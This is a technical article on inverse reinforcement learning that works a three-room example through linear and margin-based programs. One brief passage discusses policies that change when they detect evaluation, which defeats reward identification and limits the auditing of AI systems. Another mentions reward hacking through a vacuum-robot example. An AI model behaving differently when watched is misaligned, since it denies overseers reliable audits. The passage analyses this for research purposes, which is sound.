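# Inverse reinforcement learning as a mixed-integer linear program, compared with linear programming and maximum entropy

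## The inverse problem and the example used throughout

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate IRL with a self-driving car that must merge onto a congested freeway. From recordings of earlier drivers on such ramps, one can estimate how a typical driver weighs speed against safety instead of setting the weighting by hand.

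If the agent can be in only finitely many situations, and the rules for moving between them are known, IRL can be written out in full as an optimisation problem. A linear program suits behaviour that is always optimal. A maximum-entropy model assumes that the agent picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, so mistakes are unlikely but possible. A mixed-integer linear program uses yes/no variables to label each observed choice as optimal or a mistake. All three use the same model of the agent and its surroundings.

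### Markov decision processes, policies and values

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in each next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each state carries a reward R(s). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Rewards may also depend on the action, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) attaches them to states alone for simplicity, and the same convention applies below.

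A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward the agent collects from s onwards. There is no need to add up an infinite series to find it, because the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. For a policy that picks one action per state:

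V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. Each state has one such equation, called the Bellman equation. These equations are linear, and since γ is below 1, they have exactly one solution. In matrix form it is V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy. For a fixed policy, the values are therefore a linear function of the rewards, which makes it possible to use linear programming.

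The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. The test for this is local. In every state, the action the policy takes must have a Q at least as large as that of every alternative. The values of an optimal policy therefore satisfy a second Bellman equation, with a maximum over actions in it:

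V(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The term R(s) is the same for every action available in s, so it drops out of the comparison, which then depends only on the states each action leads to.

### Three rooms

The following problem is small enough to work by hand with every method. An agent moves between three rooms. At each step it must go to one of the other two rooms, and every move succeeds. The reward depends only on the room, so the unknowns are R(1), R(2) and R(3). The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

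The data are ten recorded episodes. Eight of them run 1→2→3 and two run 1→2→3→1, which makes 22 choices in all.

| Room | Choice seen | Times seen | Alternative, never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2 | 10 | go to 3 |
| 2 | go to 3 | 10 | go to 1 |
| 3 | go to 1 | 2 | go to 2 |

Each episode ends where its recording ends, and the model has no action for stopping, so the eight episodes that end in room 3 give no evidence about what the agent would have done next. The evidence about the agent's choices is therefore weaker for room 3 than for room 1. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would go from room 3 to room 1 both times with probability one in four, but would go from room 1 to room 2 all ten times with probability of about one in a thousand.

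To see the equations at work, take a guess at the reward. Most of the recordings end in room 3, so perhaps the agent simply wants to be there: R(1) = 0, R(2) = 0, R(3) = 1. The best plan under this reward is to enter room 3 as often as the doors allow, which is every second step. Then V(3) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(3), which gives V(3) = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and V(1) = V(2) = 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74. The action values follow:

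- In room 1, going to 3 is worth 4.74 and going to 2 is worth 4.26.
- In room 2, going to 3 is worth 4.74 and going to 1 is worth 4.26.
- In room 3, both moves are worth 5.26.

The guess explains the move 2→3 and allows 3→1 as one of two equally good moves. It fails in room 1, where a door leads straight to room 3 but the agent never used it in ten episodes. Either room 2 has a reward of its own, the agent made the same mistake ten times, or the guess is wrong in some less obvious way, and trying rewards one by one is a poor way to find out which.

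### The inverse problem and its uses

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the general problem of finding the reward that an agent is optimising, given the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, and either a policy or a set of recorded episodes. One of his motives was scientific. Humans and animals have no visible reward function, and a researcher who wants a computational model of their behaviour can hardly specify one by reasoning alone. Another motive was transfer. A policy specifies what to do in one particular environment, and even a slight change in that environment can make it useless, whereas the reward still applies and the agent can use it to plan again. Engineers soon found uses for IRL. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter project in which IRL recovered an expert operator's preferences over 24 features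 of flight, and reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then taught a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

IRL also matters to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because rewards written by hand go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. A standard textbook case is a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Inferring the reward from human behaviour is one way to avoid writing it by hand. Researchers can also apply IRL to AI systems themselves. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the reward signal that the models internalise stays hidden. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used IRL to extract it, concentrating on pairs of answers that the extracted reward ranked wrongly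 or scored almost equally. In tests on models trained to be less toxic, their method outperformed earlier IRL methods on several measures. That is a single task, though, and a language model is very different from a process with a short list of states and known transition probabilities. The exact methods apply to small, fully specified problems, where one can see precisely what the behaviour does and does not establish about the reward.

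### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

If R = 0 in every room, every value and action value is 0, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal, including the one in the data. The zero reward therefore fits any behaviour perfectly and is of no use. Any other constant reward has the same problem. With R = 5 in every room, for example, each value is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and all actions tie again.

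Observed choices cannot determine the unit or zero point of a reward. If we multiply a reward R by a positive number k and add a constant c in every state, the Bellman equation gives each state the value kV(s) + c/(1 − γ). The constant shifts all action values equally, and the multiplier scales the gaps between them without changing their order, so the optimal policies do not change. In the three rooms, the reward (5, 5, 7) leads to the same behaviour as (0, 0, 1), with k = 2 and c = 5, although the values are about 59.5, 59.5 and 60.5 instead of 4.7, 4.7 and 5.3.

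Fixing a scale by convention does not fully solve the problem, because rewards that are not rescalings of one another can also share an optimal policy. Consider an agent that always goes 1→3, 2→3 and 3→2, and the family of rewards (0, x, 1). The Bellman equations give V(3) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(1) for every x between 0 and 1, so the policy is optimal for all of them. An observer could not determine x even from unlimited, noise-free observation of this agent. Yet x matters when the environment changes. If room 3 is locked and the agent can stay where it is, it has no reason to prefer either remaining room when x = 0, but it settles in room 2 when x = 0.5. This somewhat weakens the argument from transfer, since the part of the reward that the old environment leaves undetermined may be the part that matters in the new one.

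The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. It is never empty, because it contains the zero reward, and it is usually large. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue of the field. Their linear program selects a reward from the set that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. This criterion is a sensible convention, but it does not come from the data. Short recordings worsen the degeneracy because they leave many states unvisited and constrain the reward less than a full policy would.

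Ambiguity also makes an inferred reward hard to evaluate. Arora and Doshi point out that its distance from the true reward is a poor measure, because rescaling alone can make it large. Counting the states in which the optimal policies for the two rewards differ is better but can also mislead, because a single wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task. They favour comparing the values that the two policies achieve under the true reward. This works only in experiments, where the experimenter chose the true reward.

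All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is collecting data. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers policies that can depend on signs of an evaluation. Behaviour alone may then fail to identify the objective, even where classical IRL would succeed. This is the more serious limit for auditing AI systems, and no optimisation method removes it.

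### Linear and mixed-integer linear programs

A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. The variables are continuous, meaning they can take any value the constraints allow. Solvers routinely handle very large LPs, and when they finish, the answer is a global optimum.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. For example, the LP that maximises x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 3, with both variables between 0 and 1, has an optimum of 1.5, reached for instance at x = y = 0.75. If x and y must each be 0 or 1, the optimum drops to 1, and rounding the LP's solution up to x = y = 1 violates the constraint. In general, then, one cannot solve a MILP by solving the LP and rounding the result. MILPs are NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every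 instance in polynomial time.

Integer variables let a program express yes-or-no decisions. A 0/1 variable can record whether an observed choice is optimal under a given reward. With one such variable for each observed choice, a program can search for a reward and a list of mistakes at the same time, and keep the list as short as possible.

### A different problem with a similar name

Mixed-integer programs appear in two related problems that the literature does not always distinguish. Both are forms of inverse optimisation, which *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes as taking decisions as input and determining an objective or constraints that make them exactly or approximately optimal. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also classifies IRL as inverse optimisation. In one of the two problems, an analyst uses a MILP to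 invert an MDP. The agent's own problem is then easy, because checking whether a policy is optimal requires only solving one system of linear equations and comparing action values. The 0/1 variables represent the analyst's uncertainty about the data. For example, *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents the policy as a table of zeros and ones and looks for the table closest to the observed policy that is optimal for some admissible reward. Its full problem also includes uncertain transition probabilities and is no longer linear.

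In inverse mixed-integer optimisation, it is the agent who solves a MILP, and the analyst wants the coefficients of the agent's objective. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026), a recent industrial example, models expert planners as solving a MILP given customer demands and current inventory, and infers from their past plans how they weigh the various costs. In such problems, even checking that a single observed plan is optimal means solving a MILP, as Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020) stress in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*. Confusingly, Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" for problems of this kind, such as learning the priorities behind a work-shift schedule. Mistakes by the agent cause trouble in this field too.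 Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, argues that methods which try to reproduce imperfect decisions end up with compromise weights, and looks instead for weights whose optimal solutions are at least as good as the observed decision in every component. In knapsack problems with deliberately degraded decisions, one standard algorithm found such weights in 76 to 98 per cent of runs with Kitaoka's loss function and in at most 16 per cent with the older one, depending on the size of the problem.

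## The linear program for a fully known, optimal policy

The linear-programming approach makes the strongest assumptions of the three. It assumes that the analyst knows the agent's entire policy, one action for every state, and that the policy is optimal in every state. Under these assumptions, linear inequalities describe the set of feasible rewards exactly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives these inequalities and a linear program that picks one reward from the set.

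### Deriving the optimality condition

Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, as before, and let P_a be the corresponding matrix if the agent takes action a in every state. The derivation is short, and Cevher's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) give a similar one.

It starts from the local test of optimality in the previous section:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

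The test is necessary because π is not optimal if a single departure improves on it. The test is also sufficient, because passing it rules out gains from any series of departures. Suppose that no single departure improves on π, and let π′ be any other policy. Then V ≥ R + γP_π′V, where V holds the values under π. Substituting this inequality into its own right-hand side gives V ≥ R + γP_π′R + γ²P_π′²V, where the right-hand side is now the value of following π′ for two steps and then returning to π. After t substitutions, the agent follows π′ for t + 1 steps before returning. Since γ^t shrinks towards zero as t grows, the right-hand side approaches the value of following π′ for ever, and V is at least as large in every state.

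Next, write out both action values. As before, R(s) drops out of the comparison, and so does γ if it is above zero, which leaves

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Stacking these inequalities for all states gives (P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0, where "≥" applies to each entry separately. Substituting V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

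Every step is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient. If the inequality is strict for every alternative action in every state, π is the only optimal policy.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted. Each row of the condition therefore requires the visits that follow the policy's action to be worth at least as much as those that follow the alternative.

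The condition is linear in R only because the policy π is fixed and both matrices therefore contain only known numbers. If the analyst also had to find the policy, P_π and the inverse would change with each candidate policy, and the condition would contain products of unknowns.

### The shape of the feasible set

Each row of the condition is an inequality with zero on its right-hand side, and the rewards that satisfy it form a half-space bounded by a plane through the origin. The feasible reward set is the intersection of these half-spaces. It is a convex cone, meaning that any non-negative multiple of a feasible reward is feasible, and so is the sum of two feasible rewards. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the set is also a convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

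Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw such a cone for a grid of six cells, each white or grey. The reward depends only on the colour, so there are two unknowns and the cone is a wedge in the plane. The policy leads to a terminal cell and, from the top right corner, goes around the grey cell. Every reward in the wedge assigns negative values to both colours, with grey low enough to make the detour optimal.

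The three rooms also have room for a cone of this kind, though not with the recorded policy. Take instead the earlier agent that goes 1→3, 2→3 and 3→2, and so ends up shuttling between rooms 2 and 3. The Bellman equations for its policy give

V(3) − V(2) = (R(3) − R(2)) / 1.9

V(2) − V(1) = R(2) − R(1)

Its choices are optimal if V(3) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(1), which now reduces to R(3) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(1), so we can infer only the ranking of the rooms' rewards from its behaviour.

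The condition also shows why constant rewards fit every policy. The rows of P_π and P_a each sum to 1, so their difference maps any constant vector to zero. Simple normalisations do not rule out all of these rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward. They point out that the uniform reward still satisfies all the constraints, and that a solver may return it, depending on the objective or on how it breaks ties.

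Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes constant rewards, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero are still feasible, as Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the 2000 paper, explains. Multiplying a feasible reward by a small positive number shrinks the gaps in value between the observed policy and the alternatives but leaves them positive, so the policy stays uniquely optimal.

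### Choosing one reward from the cone

Ng and Russell's program picks a reward by two criteria. It favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and it favours rewards that are small and mostly zero. Let G(s, a) be the entry for state s and action a on the left-hand side of the optimality condition. This is the gap by which the observed action beats action a, up to a factor of γ. The program is:

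maximise Σ over s of [ min over a ≠ π(s) of G(s, a) ] − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|

subject to G(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s and a, and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for all s

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the reward, and λ sets its weight. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* compares this penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, where a similar term keeps a model simple. It also notes that Ng and Russell allowed for other sensible criteria.

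Neither the minimum nor the absolute value is linear, but an extra variable takes care of each. For the minimum, give every state a variable m(s), put it in the objective in place of the minimum, and add the constraints

m(s) ≤ G(s, a) for every a ≠ π(s)

If the gaps in some state are 3 and 5, then m(s) can be at most 3, and maximising raises it to exactly 3, the minimum of the two. A variable u(s) with u(s) ≥ R(s) and u(s) ≥ −R(s) replaces |R(s)|, and the penalty lowers u(s) until it equals |R(s)|. With both substitutions, the whole problem is a linear program.

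Using m(s) to stand for the smallest gap works because the program maximises it. If the program had to minimise the smallest gap, m(s) would fall without limit. Linear constraints on continuous variables could not in general represent the smallest gap in that case, and the program would need 0/1 variables to record which action has it.

### What λ and Rmax do to the answer

The shuttling agent shows how much depends on λ. Each room has only one alternative, so the minimum has a single candidate, and the three gaps add up to

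1.05 R(3) + 0.95 R(2) − 2 R(1)

With Rmax = 1, each reward's contribution can be weighed against its penalty separately. The answers below come from this calculation by hand.

| λ | Reward chosen for rooms 1, 2, 3 | Ties it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.95 | (−1, 1, 1) | both moves from room 1 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | (−1, 0, 1) | none |
| 1.05 to 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | both moves from room 1 |
| above 2 | (0, 0, 0) | all moves |

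The same behaviour thus yields one reward under which rooms 2 and 3 are equally good, one under which all three rooms differ, and one under which only avoiding room 1 matters. All three rewards lie in the cone, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

The ties come from adding up the gaps, because the sum can grow while one of its terms falls to zero. This happens when λ is small. Raising R(2) to 1 widens the gap in room 3 by more than it narrows the gap in room 1, and it also slightly widens the gap in room 2. The reward with the largest total margin therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer room 3 to room 2 when it leaves room 1, even though the observed policy always goes to room 3.

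The jump to zero at λ = 2 follows a general pattern. Vaidyanath describes a critical value λ₀, above which the program returns the zero reward and below which the reward is bounded away from zero, and recommends a λ just below it. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a λ large enough to force the zero reward. When every state has one alternative, as here, this λ is the largest absolute coefficient in the sum of gaps, which is 2. In practice, they search for λ by bisection. They solve the program, lower λ if the objective is zero and raise it otherwise, and repeat until the interval is narrow.

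A λ just below the threshold gives the sparsest reward, which is not necessarily the most faithful one. For the shuttling agent, that reward is (−1, 0, 0), which leaves a tie in room 1. The result also depends on the limits placed on the reward. Zhu and colleagues' code for the automatic search allows only non-negative rewards, which lowers the threshold to 1.05 and changes the reward just below it to (0, 0, 1). This reward makes room 3 attractive rather than room 1 repellent, and the tie moves to room 3.

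The value of Rmax matters much less, and Zhu and colleagues say users can pick any positive number. Without Rmax, the program would have no finite answer whenever λ is below the threshold, because doubling a reward doubles both the margins and the penalty. The solution scales in proportion to Rmax, so setting Rmax = 100 turns (−1, 0, 1) into (−100, 0, 100) and leaves the thresholds for λ unchanged.

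### The recorded policy in the three rooms

The agent in the recordings always went 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1. Reading these choices as its full policy, the optimality condition has one inequality per room:

- In room 1, going to 2 must be at least as good as going to 3, so V(2) ≥ V(3).
- In room 2, going to 3 must be at least as good as going to 1, so V(3) ≥ V(1).
- In room 3, going to 1 must be at least as good as going to 2, so V(1) ≥ V(2).

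Together they require V(2) ≥ V(3) ≥ V(1) ≥ V(2), so all three values must be equal. If they all equal v, the Bellman equation gives every room the reward v − 0.9v = 0.1v, so only constant rewards are feasible.

The same result follows from the matrices. The policy goes round in a circle and returns to its starting room every third step, so V(1) = (R(1) + 0.9 R(2) + 0.81 R(3)) / (1 − 0.9³), and likewise for the other rooms. The denominator is 0.271, and the three gaps are

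V(2) − V(3) = (−0.09 R(1) + 0.19 R(2) − 0.10 R(3)) / 0.271

V(3) − V(1) = (−0.10 R(1) − 0.09 R(2) + 0.19 R(3)) / 0.271

V(1) − V(2) = (0.19 R(1) − 0.10 R(2) − 0.09 R(3)) / 0.271

The coefficients in each column add up to zero, so the gaps sum to zero for any reward, and if one is positive, another must be negative. For the earlier guess (0, 0, 1), the gaps are about −0.37, 0.70 and −0.33. The guess now fails in room 3 as well as in room 1, although the two moves from room 3 tied in the earlier calculation. In that calculation the agent behaved optimally after the move, but here it keeps circling, so going to room 1 means taking the long way back to room 3.

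Circling is optimal only when all three rooms have the same reward, because an agent that circles spends equal time in each. If one room had a higher reward than the other two, the agent could do better by returning to it every second step instead of every third. If two rooms had higher rewards than the third, it could do better by moving back and forth between them.

Every feasible reward therefore has a total margin of zero, so Ng and Russell's program cannot use the margin to choose between them. For any λ above zero, the optimum is R = 0, which has no penalty. With λ = 0, every constant reward between −Rmax and Rmax is equally good, and the output depends on the solver's internal workings. If the rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, the only feasible reward is one third for each room. The solver reports success in all these cases, so a careless user might conclude that the agent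 does not care where it goes, when in fact the output contains no information about the agent.

The result depends on attaching rewards to rooms alone. If rewards can also depend on the action, there is always a way out. The explicit formula in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers problems with a fixed number of steps, and the discounted version is

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a)

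Here V can take any values, and A can take any non-negative values that are zero for the actions the policy takes. Setting V to 0 everywhere and A to 1 for the unseen moves gives a reward of 0 for each recorded move and −1 for each unseen move. This reward makes circling uniquely optimal, but it explains the behavior only as a preference for the recorded moves. Rewards that depend only on the room rule this out, because R(s, a) must then be the same for every action in a room.

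### A grid with 256 states

The program does much better on a problem where the behaviour is optimal. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid in which the agent can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. With 10 per cent probability, it instead takes one of these five actions at random. They chose a true reward, computed the optimal policy and gave it to the program, with λ = 2 and Rmax = 100. In their formulation, a problem with m states and k actions has 2mk inequalities, so this one has 2,560, with 256 reward variables and 256 margin variables.

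Solving it took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor, without exploiting the many zeros in the matrices. Zhu and colleagues believe that this is much faster than other IRL methods, which typically need minutes for a grid of that size, but this is a general comparison, not a side-by-side test. They also wanted to avoid the non-convex problems that most IRL methods solve. Those methods may stop at a local optimum, so two laboratories analysing the same animal could arrive at different rewards. A convex program avoids that source of disagreement, although laboratories that choose different values of λ can still disagree.

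The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true reward. This is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards as vectors, and it equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. Adding a constant to every reward can change the similarity, even though it has no more effect on the optimal policy than multiplying by a positive number. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the optimal policy under the true reward in 94 per cent of the states.

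Ties probably explain the second figure. The constraints guarantee that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward, but in about 15 of the 256 states another action was probably just as good, up to rounding error, and the planner chose that one. As the shuttling agent showed, maximising the sum of the gaps can produce such ties. The test also used ideal inputs, with an exact policy and exact transition probabilities, on a single grid. It therefore shows that the program is practical at this size, but not how well it would work on real recordings.

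*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large, even if the transitions have a linear structure.

### Requiring a margin in every state

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the program so that no gap can close. Their version is

minimise Σ over s of |R(s)|

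subject to G(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state s and every action a ≠ π(s)

The number 1 is only a choice of unit, because any reward with strictly positive gaps can be scaled up until the smallest gap is 1. There is no λ to tune, and the zero reward is no longer feasible. For the shuttling agent, the solution is (−1, 0, 1.9), which gives all three rooms different rewards and leaves no ties.

The idea comes from support vector machines, a classification method that separates two groups of points with a plane, leaving a wide margin. Each row of the optimality condition has n coefficients, one per state, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward then corresponds to a plane through the origin with all of these points on one side. If the origin lies outside the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them, some reward makes the policy strictly optimal.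 If the origin lies on the boundary of the hull, the policy can be optimal only with ties. If it lies in the interior, only a reward of zero makes the policy optimal.

This classification needs a small correction when rewards depend only on states. Constant rewards always satisfy the condition, so the origin can never be in the interior in the full space. The coefficients in each row sum to zero, so the points lie in a flat slice of the space, and it makes more sense to classify by where the origin lies within that slice. In the three rooms, the slice is a plane and the points are the corners of a triangle centred on the origin, so no line through the origin in that plane has all three corners on one side.

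The margin protects against errors in the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio assume that the analyst knows the policy but has to estimate the transitions from samples. Suppose some reward with an L1 norm of 1 gives a gap of at least β in every state. They prove that if no coefficient in the estimated condition is off by more than β/2, the recovered reward also makes the policy optimal under the true transitions. An error of ε in the coefficients can reduce a gap by at most ε times the L1 norm of the reward. The constraints keep every estimated gap at 1 or more, and minimising the norm keeps it at or below 1/(β − ε), so for ε up to β/2 no gap can fall below zero.

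From this they derive how many samples are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, for n states and k actions:

samples ≥ (64 / αβ²) × [ ((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)² ]² × log(4nk / δ)

Here the probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start is at least α. The bound grows as n² log(nk), where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. The version they published later in 2019 replaces n² with d², where d is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. On Zhu and colleagues' grid, this would reduce that factor from 65,536 to 25.

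Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each. They estimated the transition probabilities from varying numbers of samples, gave the same estimates to their program and to Ng and Russell's, and checked whether each recovered reward made the policy optimal under the true transitions. Their program's success rate rose to almost 100 per cent, while Ng and Russell's stayed far lower. The first version of the paper also included a smaller test with ten states and ten actions, and the published version added three other IRL methods, which also did much worse than their program.

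This is good evidence that margins help when the transitions are uncertain, but the comparison favored the new method. All the problems had a strictly positive β, which the method requires. Ng and Russell's program often picks a reward on the edge of the cone, as it did for the shuttling agent, where the slightest error in the transitions can violate an inequality. With exact transitions, both programs would have passed the test every time. The discount factor was also only 0.1, so the agent gave very little weight to future rewards. With five states, raising it to 0.9, as in the three-room example, would multiply the bound by about 70,000 if nothing else changed.

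More samples would not help with the recorded policy in the three rooms, where the transitions are already known exactly. The three constraints of Komanduru and Honorio's program add up to 0 ≥ 3, so the solver reports infeasibility. This is a clearer warning than a reward of zero, but it does not show the source of the conflict. Dropping any one of the three inequalities would allow a non-constant reward. The agent made the choices in rooms 1 and 2 ten times each and the choice in room 3 only twice, but neither program uses these counts.

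## How far linear programming reaches with incomplete or imperfect demonstrations

The linear programs so far require the agent's whole policy, and every choice in it must be optimal. Recordings of real behaviour seldom meet either condition, because they miss some states and contain choices that no sensible reward explains. Neither defect necessarily requires integer variables, so it is worth checking whether an LP is enough before using a MILP, which is harder to solve.

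### Data that cover only some states

Ng and Russell's condition needs an action for every state, because it computes the values from the policy. When some actions are missing, the values can stay in the program as unknowns next to the rewards, under two sets of linear constraints:

V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every observed choice of a in s

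The formulation requires V ≥ Q for every action in every state, with equality for the observed choices. According to Chan and colleagues, Erkin and co-authors derived a formulation of this kind in 2010 using complementary slackness, the linear programming rule that a variable can be positive only if its matching constraint holds with equality. Here the variable is how often the agent takes an action in a state, and the constraint is V ≥ Q.

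A state is observed if the demonstrations show a choice in it, and the data are closed if the observed actions lead only to observed states. When the data are closed, a reward R satisfies the constraints, together with some V, if and only if the observed choices are optimal under R.

If the observed choices are optimal, the optimal values satisfy both sets of constraints. Conversely, suppose R and V satisfy the constraints. Applying the inequalities repeatedly, as in the derivation of the optimality condition, shows that V(s) is at least the value of every policy. The equalities form a complete system of Bellman equations on the observed states, since every next state has its own equation. The only solution of that system is the value of following the observed choices, so following them earns V(s), and no policy earns more.

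Unobserved states that only the alternatives lead to are not a problem. Overstating V in those states raises the alternatives' estimated value, which makes the constraints harder to satisfy, so it doesn't improve the program's solution.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove a related result for problems with a fixed number of steps. A reward makes an expert's policy optimal from the start exactly when the expert's actions are optimal in the states the expert can reach, regardless of behaviour elsewhere. The set of states a policy can reach is closed by definition, but the set of states in a handful of recordings may not be, because each recording stops somewhere and may leave its last state without a recorded action. If the transition probabilities must also come from the recordings, there is a second gap that more recordings of the same kind cannot fill. In that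 case, Lazzati and colleagues aim to learn two sets instead of the feasible set itself, namely the largest learnable set inside it and the smallest learnable set containing it.

### When an observed action leads to an unobserved state

The three-room data are closed only because of the two longer episodes. If those had also stopped in room 3, the recordings would contain the moves 1→2 and 2→3 ten times each, but no choice in room 3.

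The reward (0, 1, −1) makes room 3 the worst of the three. The best plan is then to go back and forth between rooms 1 and 2, so the recorded move 2→3 is a mistake. This reward still satisfies the constraints, with V(1) = 4.95, V(2) = 5.5 and V(3) = 5, although the true value of room 3 is only about 3.74. The demonstration includes no choice in room 3, so the program bounds V(3) only from below, and an inflated V(3) makes the move into room 3 look worthwhile. The same three values would satisfy the constraints even if R(3) were −1000.

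The missing requirement is that V(3) equal the action value of at least one move out of room 3. The solutions to this either-or condition do not form a convex set, so no LP can describe them. If the reward were fixed, minimising V would lower each value to the right level, which is the standard way to solve an MDP by linear programming. In the inverse problem the reward is also unknown, and a penalty on V is traded off against the rest of the objective, so it does not guarantee this.

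With only one state missing, two LPs give the exact answer, one for each move the agent could have made there. If the agent would have gone 3→1, only constant rewards are feasible, as before. If it would have gone 3→2, the feasible rewards are those with R(2) ≥ R(3) ≥ R(1), which include the constant ones.

Other authors have filled the gap with assumptions. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, use a convex quadratic program to find the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior, but this also needs the full policy. For unobserved states, they mention the naive option of averaging the transition probabilities over all actions. Zhu and colleagues drop unvisited states from the problem and rescale the remaining probabilities. If an action leads only to dropped states, they treat it as leaving the agent where it is. The following results show how each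 treatment affects the shortened three-room data.

| Treatment of room 3 | Rewards accepted |
|---|---|
| Try each possible move | R(2) ≥ R(3) ≥ R(1) |
| Require only V ≥ Q | R(2) ≥ R(1) and R(2) ≥ R(3) |
| Average over both moves | (0, 3, 4) but not (0, 10, 1), among others |
| Drop the room | R(2) ≥ R(1), with any R(3) |

Requiring only V ≥ Q never rejects a feasible reward, but it can accept infeasible ones because it loses the comparison between rooms 3 and 1. Averaging can both accept infeasible rewards and reject feasible ones. It accepts (0, 3, 4), under which the agent should go straight from room 1 to room 3 instead of making the recorded move to room 2. It rejects (0, 10, 1), although both recorded moves are strictly optimal under that reward, because it assumes the agent is equally likely to make either move in room 3, which undervalues that room.

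Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. Ten missing states with five actions each already give almost ten million LPs.

### Slack variables for mistaken choices

Closed data can still contain mistakes. The usual remedy is to let each constraint give way at a price. For every observed state, with values computed along the observed choices as in Ng and Russell's program, require

Q(s, observed action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε − ξ(s) for every other action a

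and minimise Σ w(s) ξ(s), with every ξ(s) ≥ 0. Here ε is the margin, ξ(s) is the slack, and w(s) is a weight, such as the number of times the recordings show the choice. The whole problem is still an LP. The margin is indispensable, because without it the zero reward satisfies everything at no cost.

For the full three-room data, with margin 1 and weights 10, 10 and 2, the zero reward makes all moves tie, so each slack is 1 and the weighted sum of the slacks is 22. The three gaps in value between the observed moves and their alternatives always sum to zero, so the three slacks must sum to at least 3. The weighted sum is smallest when all the slack is in room 3, which has the lowest weight. The minimum is therefore 6, with gaps of 1, 1 and −2 in the three rooms.

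The reward follows from these gaps. Setting V(1) = 0, which is allowed because a constant makes no difference, gives V(3) = 1/0.9 = 1.11 and V(2) = 2.22. Subtracting the discounted value of the next room from each gives

R(1) = −2, R(2) = 1.22, R(3) = 1.11

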